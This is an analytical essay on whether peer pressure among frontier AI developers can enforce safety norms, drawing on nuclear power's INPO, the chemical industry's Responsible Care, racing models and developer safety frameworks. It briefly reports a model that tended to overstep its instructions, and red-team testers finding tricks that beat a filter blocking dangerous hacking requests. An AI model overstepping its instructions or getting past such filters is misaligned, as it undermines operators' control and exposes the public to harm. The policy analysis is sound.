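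Competition lawyers disagree more about guidance than about exemptions. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce article opposed a special law, and several wanted the agencies to explain how they would apply the existing one. One noted that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. Another objected even to weighing safety against competition, citing the engineers' case, and thought agencies had neither the authority nor the expertise to do it. A third preferred direct regulation of AI, because the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep it safe. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name its experts, so the article is more useful for their arguments than for how many took each side.

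In December 2024, the agencies withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they had issued in 2000. A company can still ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a specific plan, but a favourable answer would not stop a private plaintiff from suing.

Neither the information-sharing exemptions nor Felstead's exception for pauses would legalise a boycott. Developers could warn one another that a company had skipped its tests, but each would still have to decide alone whether to stop dealing with it.

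## When the victims are outsiders: peer pressure in nuclear power and chemicals

Competition law lets a developer stop dealing with a reckless rival, as long as it decides alone, but the developer also has to want to. Comics, chefs and magicians punish people who harm others in their trade, whereas safety norms mostly protect outsiders. If a developer releases an unsafe model, the victims may not know which company to blame, and its rivals may lose nothing or even gain its customers. The creative trades therefore don't show that AI developers would enforce a safety norm.

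Nuclear power and chemicals are better tests, because an accident in either industry can kill people who have nothing to do with it.

### What a rival has to lose

Shared blame means that the public or the government holds a whole trade responsible for what one member did. Suppose the dog walker with eight dogs loses control of them and one bites a child. If parents blame only him, his colleagues gain his clients, but if the town bans dog walking, all eight walkers lose their livelihoods.

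Shared blame can make punishment worthwhile even for someone who doesn't care about the child. Say a ban would cost each walker $30,000, and taking eight dogs raises the chance of a ban by ten percentage points. Each colleague then expects to lose $3,000. In the earlier example, shunning the rule-breaker cost a colleague $2,000, so she should shun him if her shunning alone would stop him. If the chance of a ban rises by only five points, she expects to lose $1,500 and leaves him alone.

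Fear of regulation works in much the same way, since a stricter rule binds careful walkers too. Colleagues may also share the cost of the accident itself, for instance if they all pay into a fund that covers one another's damages. Or they may act out of conscience, even at a loss to themselves.

Nash studied American trade associations and found environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking self-control. This is consistent with the idea that firms adopt codes because they share the blame for one another's failures. Enforcing a code is harder, because a bad reputation hurts every firm in the industry and each would rather another firm repaired it. For this reason, Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists free riding among the main obstacles to self-regulation.

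### Grades in a private room

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The commission that investigated told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside stricter government rules. That December, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

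One of those executives, Walter McCarthy of Detroit Edison, told the others that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) explains why he was probably right. Electricity can come from other sources, so a single accident could lead a government to close every reactor. Several European countries decided to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. Joseph Rees took the title of his book, *Hostages of Each Other*, from McCarthy's remark. The book presents the industry's transformation after Three Mile Island as a surprising success for self-regulation. Officials told Rees that each utility had kept to itself before the accident.

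The Oil Spill Commission, which investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, described INPO's methods in detail because it wanted something similar for offshore drilling. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write up and discuss their findings. They watched operators respond to events in a simulator, and they avoided checklists so that plants wouldn't just learn to tick boxes.

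Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives and reveals every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40 percent of sites were getting a 1, and 10 to 15 percent a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant has a 4 must account for the grade on the spot. At dinner afterwards, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1, which a former chief nuclear officer compared to winning an Academy Award.

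The public never sees the grades, so the reputational sanction operates only among a couple of dozen people.

The grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an industry-owned mutual, covers damage at the plants. Its staff may look at the grades, and it charges better plants lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and could quickly find its insurance in doubt. No utility had ever left. Because the insurer is a mutual, the utilities also pay for one another's accidents, so some of the harm from a badly run plant falls directly on its peers.

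INPO also meets four times a year with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, and is supposed to warn it of serious problems at particular plants.

### Asleep at Peach Bottom

The Oil Spill Commission describes Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, as the case that established INPO's power. By its account, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant, and INPO's criticism then contributed to several executives losing their jobs.

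INPO's own account is less flattering to it. In January 1988 its president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and a senior executive at the company forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988). Pate wrote that INPO had found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant a grade of 5. Management was defensive, so Pate wrote a special letter and went to Philadelphia to speak privately with the chief executive. In late 1986 the grade improved slightly, to a 4.

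On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. The company had hired six General Electric engineers to make the control room more professional, and they alerted the NRC after telling managers achieved nothing. Staff later described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everybody in it was asleep.

INPO had warned the company for more than two years, and had given the plant its lowest grade, a 5, fifteen months before the shutdown, but the company still didn't meet its standards. The Oil Spill Commission writes that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but this one didn't. Pate had an interest in showing that INPO had given plenty of warning, but Austin, who had every reason to dispute that history, accepted that management had responded inadequately.

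INPO had more influence once the plant was closed, but the company still resisted. It asked for a panel of industry advisers, then sent the NRC a recovery plan that the panel had not properly reviewed. The company blamed the operators, while INPO blamed head office. When INPO's team returned in October 1987 and reported more problems, the chief executive asked why they were raising them when the company had just reorganised. In his letter, Pate objected that operators had lost their jobs while nobody at head office seemed to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

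Two months later the company announced that its chief executive would retire, and it hired a new president and a new head of nuclear operations from other utilities, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). The plant was still closed in January 1989. By then the NRC had imposed a $1.25 million fine over the affair, the largest in the agency's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989).

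### Peers or the regulator?

At Peach Bottom, most of the pressure came from the regulator, which closed the plant and kept it closed, so the company lost money every month it failed to satisfy its critics. The company's peers mainly contributed judgement. Pate warned its board in August 1987 that its plan might well satisfy the NRC without fixing anything at head office, but the NRC also rejected the plan. The NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1988) attributed the company's eventual change of heart to "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations."

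Utility executives tend to give their peers more credit. Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that the involvement of chief executives was the key to INPO's success. He said he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors but knew less about some of its coal units. His account is believable, although executives have reason to prefer an explanation in which federal penalties matter little.

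The NRC was not an especially strict regulator. A history quoted in Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) describes it as deferring to INPO on plant management in the mid-1980s. In 1987 an NRC official complained that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself", according to *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a critical report by the watchdog group POGO. Constant federal pressure is therefore unlikely to explain the industry's improvement, but the executives at INPO's private meetings all knew that the NRC could close a plant.

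Taylor and Wolak report that American reactors produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and almost 91 percent in 2010. The Oil Spill Commission reports that emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. Nobody can say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because both INPO and the NRC have overseen every American reactor since 1979. Owners also had their own financial reason to improve, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

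The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and INPO, the industry's own inspector, can also fail at the same time. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel, leaving only a pencil-thin layer holding back the radioactive coolant. Sullivan reports in *US Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* that NRC officials had delayed the inspection, partly to spare the plant's finances. INPO's regular visits had not prevented the problem either. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

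### Responsible Care

Chemical companies also tried peer pressure, but with much weaker backing. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In the United States, favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that hardly anyone distinguished between companies, except people who lived within a few miles of a plant, so companies shared the blame for one another's failures.

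The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, which began in Canada in 1985. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association made it a condition of membership in 1989. The association's roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, on matters from pollution to emergency planning. The codes prescribed activities but let each company decide what results to achieve. For example, a member had to keep reducing waste, but could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

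Members assessed their own progress each year, and each member's chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member but never did in the first decade, partly because competition law discourages penalties among competitors. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist."

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care could work through informal pressure alone. They used data on the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

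King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and product would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A firm's score was the average for its facilities, with larger ones counting for more. They then compared how fast members' and non-members' scores improved.

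Larger and better-known firms were more likely to join, as one would expect if they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. So were firms that polluted more than others making similar products. After joining, members' scores improved by 0.045 points a year less than those of comparable non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, since yearly changes in the score had a standard deviation of about 0.4.

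A simpler measure, the yearly percentage cut in toxic emissions, gave a similar result. Other things being equal, non-members' yearly cuts were about 11 percentage points larger after 1990 than in 1987 to 1989, while members' were only about 2 points larger. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have made poor performers look like everyone else and drawn scrutiny towards firms outside the programme.

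The study also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. The difference was no longer significant, but few firms changed status, so there was little data to compare. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier. The study therefore can't establish that Responsible Care made pollution worse, but it is fairly good evidence that the programme didn't make members cleaner than other firms.

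### Fewer accidents, more pollution

Later studies had more data and tried harder to separate the programme's effect from differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods predicted participation from whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, since that earlier membership couldn't be a response to the programme. They estimated that taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year.

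The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of 0.66. The size of the benefit is therefore quite uncertain, but both methods suggest that the program reduced accidents.

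Shared blame may explain the difference. An explosion makes the news, embarrasses every chemical company and wrecks the owner's plant, whereas few people notice an extra ton of routine emissions. King and Lenox add that pollution mainly harms chemical companies' reputation, which they can also protect by influencing public opinion, whereas overfishing depletes the fish that fishermen depend on. If AI developers are similar, shared blame would make them enforce norms against embarrassing public failures more than norms against harms that are slow or hard to trace.

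From 2005 the association required members to obtain independent certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. An auditor can find a shortfall, but someone still has to penalise the company for it. King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes use impartial checks and also rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

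The programme still exists. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) counts nearly 1,200 facilities that undergo outside audits. Since 2017, members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45 percent, while hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2 percent as more facilities reported them. These figures come from the industry itself and include no comparison with non-members.

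### The two industries compared

The six conditions for enforcement separate the two programmes quite well. The chemical column describes Responsible Care before it required outside certification.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches are visible | Experts from other plants inspect every site | Members assess themselves |
| The rule is clear | INPO grades each site from 1 to 5 | Codes prescribe activities and leave results open |
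| Someone is willing to punish | Other chief executives, the insurer and the NRC | The association offers help and expels nobody |
| The violator depends on the punishers | A plant needs insurance and a licence | Most firms do business without belonging |
| Future dealings matter enough | Plants run for decades, and price regulation limits the gain from risk | Firms last, but compete on cost |
| Outsiders do not rescue the violator | No customer can reopen a plant the NRC has closed | Customers can keep buying |

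INPO's members created the first two conditions themselves, and AI developers could probably copy much of what they did. The fourth and sixth conditions depend heavily on the NRC, which King and Lenox, borrowing from Rees, call a "regulatory gorilla in the closet." By their count, INPO had shown the NRC its assessments only twice, so it evidently seldom needed to act on the threat. No American agency licenses frontier models the way the NRC licenses reactors.

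Price regulation also made it easier for nuclear executives to cooperate. Utilities seldom competed for customers, so an executive could lend his best engineers to a struggling plant without helping a rival take his business. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers.

Competition doesn't always make an industry less safe, though. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of American reactors to independent companies, which sold electricity at unregulated prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that both safety and output improved after the sales. But reactor owners compete differently from AI developers. A reactor is cheap to run once it is built, so its owner earns more mainly by keeping it running, which, like safety, depends on good maintenance. An owner can't win a market by starting a slightly more powerful reactor a month before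 its rivals, but a developer may gain that kind of lead by cutting a test short.

INPO's inspections would also be harder to copy in a competitive industry, because they let a rival's employees examine almost everything. Reactor designs are fairly standard, but oil companies' technology varies more, and the Oil Spill Commission noted that these companies might fear revealing secrets or facing antitrust claims. Frontier developers have the same worries, and their most valuable secrets are the methods and models that an inspector would need to see.

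Shared blame might be weak in AI. Taylor and Wolak contrast nuclear power with banking, where the public was angry after the 2008 financial crisis but the industry carried on because people thought the economy needed it. If businesses and governments come to depend on AI as they depend on banks, a disaster at one developer may do the others little harm. They might even gain its customers if people blame only that developer.

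## What a frontier developer gains and loses by breaking a safety norm

A developer that cuts a safety test short mainly gains time. It may reach customers a few weeks before its rivals, and it can move its staff and computers to the next model sooner. Whether punishment outweighs this gain depends on how much the lead is worth. The most valuable lead is one that decides which developer dominates the industry. Nobody has observed such a lead yet, so economists have begun to model it.

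### The prize for arriving first

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) imagines three developers going through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

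A developer that spends more on capability finishes sooner, so it collects its profits earlier and has a better chance of becoming the commercial leader. Each month's head start improves its odds against a rival by about 8 percent, so a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time instead of a third. But finishing sooner leaves less time for safety research, which raises the risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe at any of the three companies wipes out the future profits of all three.

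Suppose one developer is deciding whether to take an extra month. With Gan's numbers, the delay costs it 0.25 percent of what it expects to earn because the profits come later, and another 2.5 percent because a rival becomes likelier to win the prize. In return, a catastrophe becomes less likely. But the developer controls only its own models, so waiting alone brings a third of the safety that all three would gain by waiting together. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by everyone would cut the risk by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. (Gan measures risk as a hazard that adds up over time, which is close to a probability only when it is small.)

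If a common rule makes all three developers wait, nobody's odds of winning change and each gets the full reduction in risk. Each loses only the 0.25 percent from the month's delay, so waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by that much, one thirty-third of the reduction a racing developer would require. A racing developer ignores both the danger its haste creates for the other two and the fact that any gain in its odds lowers theirs. Even under the common rule, this calculation omits harm to everyone else, because Gan counts only what the developers stand to lose.

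| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures describe an assumed scenario and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share. The model takes the 18-month race as given and calculates how much slower the same companies would go under a common rule. The result, 69 months, depends on all the model's assumptions.

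Gan also tried a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, which a common rule lowers to 3.8 percent, but the prize then explains less of the difference between racing and coordinating. If the chance is below about 12 percent, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, developers don't choose the assumed racing speed, however strong the contest. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size.

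### Slowing down alone

Gan then has one developer cut its capability research to 0.06 percent, the level set by the common rule, while the other two choose their own levels. Those two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three. By Gan's formula, the developer that slowed would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from a third to about 1 percent.

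A voluntary pledge by all three developers to go slowly would not hold in this model either. At the slow pace, an extra month of delay adds so little safety that each would gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that sets no limit on speed.

Racing developers also partly offset norms about safety effort by doing more capability research. If every developer has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the racing developers raise their capability research to the remaining 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent.

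But in Gan's model, developers choose their speeds once and can't respond to one another. Nobody can detect or punish a violation, so a pledge is bound to fail. The model is useful for estimating how tempting it is to break a norm, but we can't use it to tell whether peers could overcome that temptation.

### What if rivals can respond?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes two profit-seeking firms that can at any time change how fast they develop their models. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, which is slower than the firms' maximum development speed. Whenever the leading firm's models are ahead of safety knowledge, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

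If that risk is low, the firms race, because growth is worth more to them than safety. If it is high, a leader does better to slow down at least briefly, even against a rival that never does. In between, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Both would earn more at a safe pace, but if each expects the other to race whatever happens, racing is still its best response. The firms can keep each other to the safe pace by threatening to race from then on if either departs from it.

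This works less well if the firms hide their progress. Suppose each can see the other's models only on release, six months after they are built, and that safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. A firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead equal to three months of development at full speed, and its rival can't undo that lead by racing later. In the middle range of risk, the safe pace may hold only up to a certain delay, beyond which each firm does better by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators such as METR work inside the company.

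The injured firm in this model punishes its rival by racing too, which is not a reputational sanction and puts the public at greater risk. The threat also depends on both firms believing that a disaster is fairly likely. Fudenberg and Koh assume the firms agree on this, but real developers may not. A developer that thinks the risk is small will want to race whatever its rival threatens.

### What the punishment would have to cost

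These models help fill in the deterrence condition, although the dollar amounts in this example are invented. Suppose commercial leadership is worth $300 billion. In Gan's contest, a developer that gets a month ahead of two level rivals raises its chance of winning from 33.3 to 35 percent, which is worth about $5 billion, ignoring any extra sales in the meantime. If others have an 80 percent chance of noticing the breach and a 50 percent chance of punishing it, and d is 0.9, the norm holds only if punishment costs the developer at least about $1.4 billion every year from then on.

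If the punishers relent after one year, the sanction has to cost the developer about $14 billion in that year to deter it. The timing matters because a developer that expects the contest to end in 18 months has little reason to fear what its peers might do in the third year.

Someone has to be able and willing to inflict losses on that scale. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from court sentencing tools to frontier models. It describes developers' voluntary commitments as the most weakly designed of the six, and as the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems.

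### Who could impose the cost

Business customers could most easily punish a developer for breaking a safety norm, because they can buy from another developer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that responsible practices sometimes help a company with customers, but he gives no example. The effect is probably strongest where a safety failure is also a defect in the product. For example, a business would soon notice if a model tended to overstep its instructions, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, but it may never learn, or much care, that a model gives strangers too much help with a biological weapon. The diamond dealers' norms had the same limitation, since they worked only when they captured something the market valued.

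Consumers are even less likely to punish a developer for moving too fast. The four subscribers who sued over the alleged slowdown agreement aren't representative of the public, but their suit shows that customers may object to joint restraint.

Cloud and chip companies have far more power over developers. Gan treats computing power as a developer's main input, and a developer that lost it could neither train new models nor serve customers. But these suppliers sell more when developers race. Google runs a cloud business while competing at the frontier, so it would struggle to convince anyone that it had cut off a rival purely for safety. Nvidia signed the White House accord, but the accord sets no penalties. Suppliers are therefore more a potential threat than a proven one, and a safety norm can't rely on them until one has given up a large customer to enforce it.

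Investors have mixed motives too, since they might pay less for a company they expect to face lawsuits or a ban, but they also pay for growth. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would hold off on going public that year while it continued its safety efforts. OpenAI may have expected the stock market to make caution harder, or it may have thought investors would value the caution later. Neither company's plans show investors punishing a developer for breaking a norm.

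Frontier developers have no obvious equivalent of the reactor owners' mutual insurer, which charged safer plants less. An ordinary insurer could still ask for test results before covering a developer. But it would need data on enough past accidents to set a price, and the worst possible AI accidents have no precedent.

Governments can quickly do a developer serious harm, as the US export-control order against Claude Fable 5 showed. But no one can count on them to support a safety norm. Huamani and Chan write that the White House has endorsed competition between developers because it doesn't want the US to lose its edge over China, and they list President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a slowdown.

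### What rivals could withhold

Chefs can punish another chef who copies them by refusing to answer his questions. Frontier developers also share some information, partly through the Frontier Model Forum. According to Felstead, its members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Felstead found very few public details about how they share information, so outsiders can't easily tell how much a member would lose by being shut out.

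Suppose one member discovers that criminals have found a way around models' refusals, and warns everyone except a developer that recently skipped its tests. That developer's model stays vulnerable longer. Withholding the warning also endangers the people the norm is supposed to protect, whereas a chef who withholds a recipe hurts only the copier. If the public blames the whole industry for a resulting attack, the punishers suffer too. They would be wise to keep sharing warnings about urgent threats, even with a violator.

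Other kinds of help are safer to withhold. Felstead lists joint testing, reports of accidents and near-misses, safety methods, shared computing for safety work and the development of common standards. A developer shut out of standard-setting might have to accept tests that its rivals designed. But developers often publish their safety methods, and they can't withhold published methods from a violator. They also can't threaten to stop sharing the knowledge that rivals want most, how to make models more capable, because they already keep it secret.

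A developer can evidently build advanced models without belonging to the Forum, as xAI and the Chinese developers did, none of whom were on Felstead's list of members. Felstead hopes that closer collaboration would make developers depend on one another more. That would make exclusion a stronger sanction, but it would also increase the risks under competition law.

### The race to the top

Amodei is more optimistic about pressure among competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says Anthropic has tried to make companies compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". One company shows a responsible practice is possible, and others adopt it to avoid losing out. The main pressure he describes comes from recruits, who tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

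This is still deterrence in a sense, because a developer that ignores a good practice loses business or staff it could have had. It also avoids much of the free-rider problem, since a customer who prefers a careful developer can buy from it without organising a boycott or accusing anyone.

Amodei calls these effects "very strong" and says that people underestimate them because they are often implicit and decentralised. This may be true, but such effects are hard to check, and the theory reflects well on the company he runs. He also acknowledges that the race to the top works best if the responsible company is in the lead, but that by staying in the lead it speeds up the whole field.

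The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence for his view. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, that eleven other companies have followed Anthropic in adopting one, and that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A practice that one company began voluntarily became a legal duty for others, a bigger effect than comedians or chefs achieved.

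It is less clear that competition caused companies to adopt frameworks. They had promised them to governments at the Seoul summit, so some may have been responding to officials rather than to customers or recruits. A framework also takes fairly little effort to write, particularly if it is vague.

Expensive practices have spread less easily. Anthropic's plans once pointed towards protecting its models against theft by governments. Williams and Freund explain that since February 2026 this standard has appeared only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, although the company kept its existing protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises "a significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguard, but only if Anthropic could do so at comparable or lower effort or cost, and the company says it won't necessarily delay a model to keep the promise. Williams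 and Freund welcome this commitment as support for a race to the top. Its explicit limit on effort and cost also confirms the sceptics' point that firms copy what is cheap.

Embedded evaluators will be a better test of Amodei's theory. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving an outside team ongoing access much like an employee's, and by November it had begun working with one. This is a bigger sacrifice than publishing a document, because outsiders see the company's secrets and mistakes. If rivals grant the same access without a law requiring it, the theory will have much stronger support than the frameworks provide.

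### When one breach excuses the next

Some frameworks make a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

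Critics objected to this clause at the time, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI has not abandoned the framework that contains the clause, and in May 2026 it still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

The conditions are sensible, but they may not stop standards from slipping. Suppose three developers' safeguards each block 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, and one of them releases a model that blocks only 90. People with bad intentions will use that model. A second developer can then argue that lowering its own safeguards to 92 adds hardly any danger, since anyone it lets through could already use the first developer's model, and that it is still more protective than the first. The third can make the same argument, and both can repeat it if the first developer later drops to 80.

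Each step may look harmless, but together they remove the safe alternatives. Even if the first developer then repairs its model, the danger remains, because the other two now let more requests through. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether it would raise its requirements again in that case.

A comedian who steals jokes loses bookings, and other comedians don't gain permission to steal. Under a clause like OpenAI's, a breach may instead let competitors relax safeguards they find burdensome. The clause could still deter a breach if the first developer feared that response, like the threat to race in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But the threat is weak because, although the first developer would lose its advantage in speed or convenience, much of the added danger would fall on the public. The developer would also share any criticism with the competitors that followed it.

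Anthropic had a similar clause. Its first framework, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund report that the second version broadened this considerably. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, in which case Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

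Until February 2026, Anthropic promised strong safeguards but could relax them if rivals were careless. That month it dropped its commitment to pause and began promising a lower level of safeguards, which it will exceed under certain conditions. Two of these conditions apply to what it calls "highly capable" models. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

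The second commitment applies only if all rivals are careful, so a single careless one can release Anthropic from it. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that is a weaker promise. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know which case applies, so a false belief that one rival has been careless could have the same effect as a real breach.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund largely agree, and prefer openness about this to a promise that the company would probably not have kept. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. An honest conditional promise is easier to believe, but every competitor can infer from it that if one developer becomes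 careless, others will too.

### Calls to slow down together

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research.

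Kaplan had already told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed slowing AI progress so that safety work could keep up. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday, September 12. But Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first, embedded evaluators. The second, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, required coordination across the whole industry and, in part, the government's help. The third required agreement between countries. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include limits on speed, and said Anthropic had taken some first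 steps towards following it voluntarily.

Huamani and Chan point out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. The companies' executives asked for a joint slowdown instead, which suggests they expected to lose more by slowing down alone than they could gain in reputation. They evidently didn't expect disapproval to restrain a rival that didn't slow down. Their proposals fit Gan's result that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

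The executives may have had other motives. Karpf grants that Amodei may be sincere but notes that his company was winning the race, and a rule that slows everyone equally tends to preserve the leader's position. "We can't stop unless they do" is also convenient for any competitor to say. And developers do sometimes hold back alone, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra that same month. But shelving one model is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing all research for a year, so the executives may be willing to shelve a model and still doubt that they could survive a year-long slowdown.

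Their doubts may also be self-fulfilling. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that would both prefer a safe pace will race if each is convinced the other will. Public support for a slowdown might weaken that conviction. But an executive can endorse a slower pace without giving anything up, and rivals can't tell from the endorsement whether the company has slowed the work it does in private.

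## Seeing and judging a breach of a safety norm

Peer enforcement needs visible breaches and clear rules. In frontier AI, breaches are hardest to see and rules are least clear for the norms that restrain developers most. A developer can break a safety norm without anyone outside the company noticing, whereas a comic who steals a joke has to tell it in public, often with other comics watching. Even when outsiders notice something odd, they may not agree that it broke a rule.

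### What outsiders can see

Publication is the easiest norm to check, because anyone can see on the day of release whether a developer has posted a system card with its new model. This is how critics caught xAI releasing a model without one.

It is harder to tell whether the tests behind a report were good enough. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published with a new coding model in February 2026, is fairly open about its tests. Expert testers spent 1,375 hours attacking one of the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and found six tricks that beat it on every example they tried. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built another such trick in about ten hours. OpenAI decided the remaining risk was small enough to release the model, partly because it expected its monitoring to catch people who use such tricks. A reader can disagree with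 that decision, but can't repeat the tests or find out which ones OpenAI never ran.

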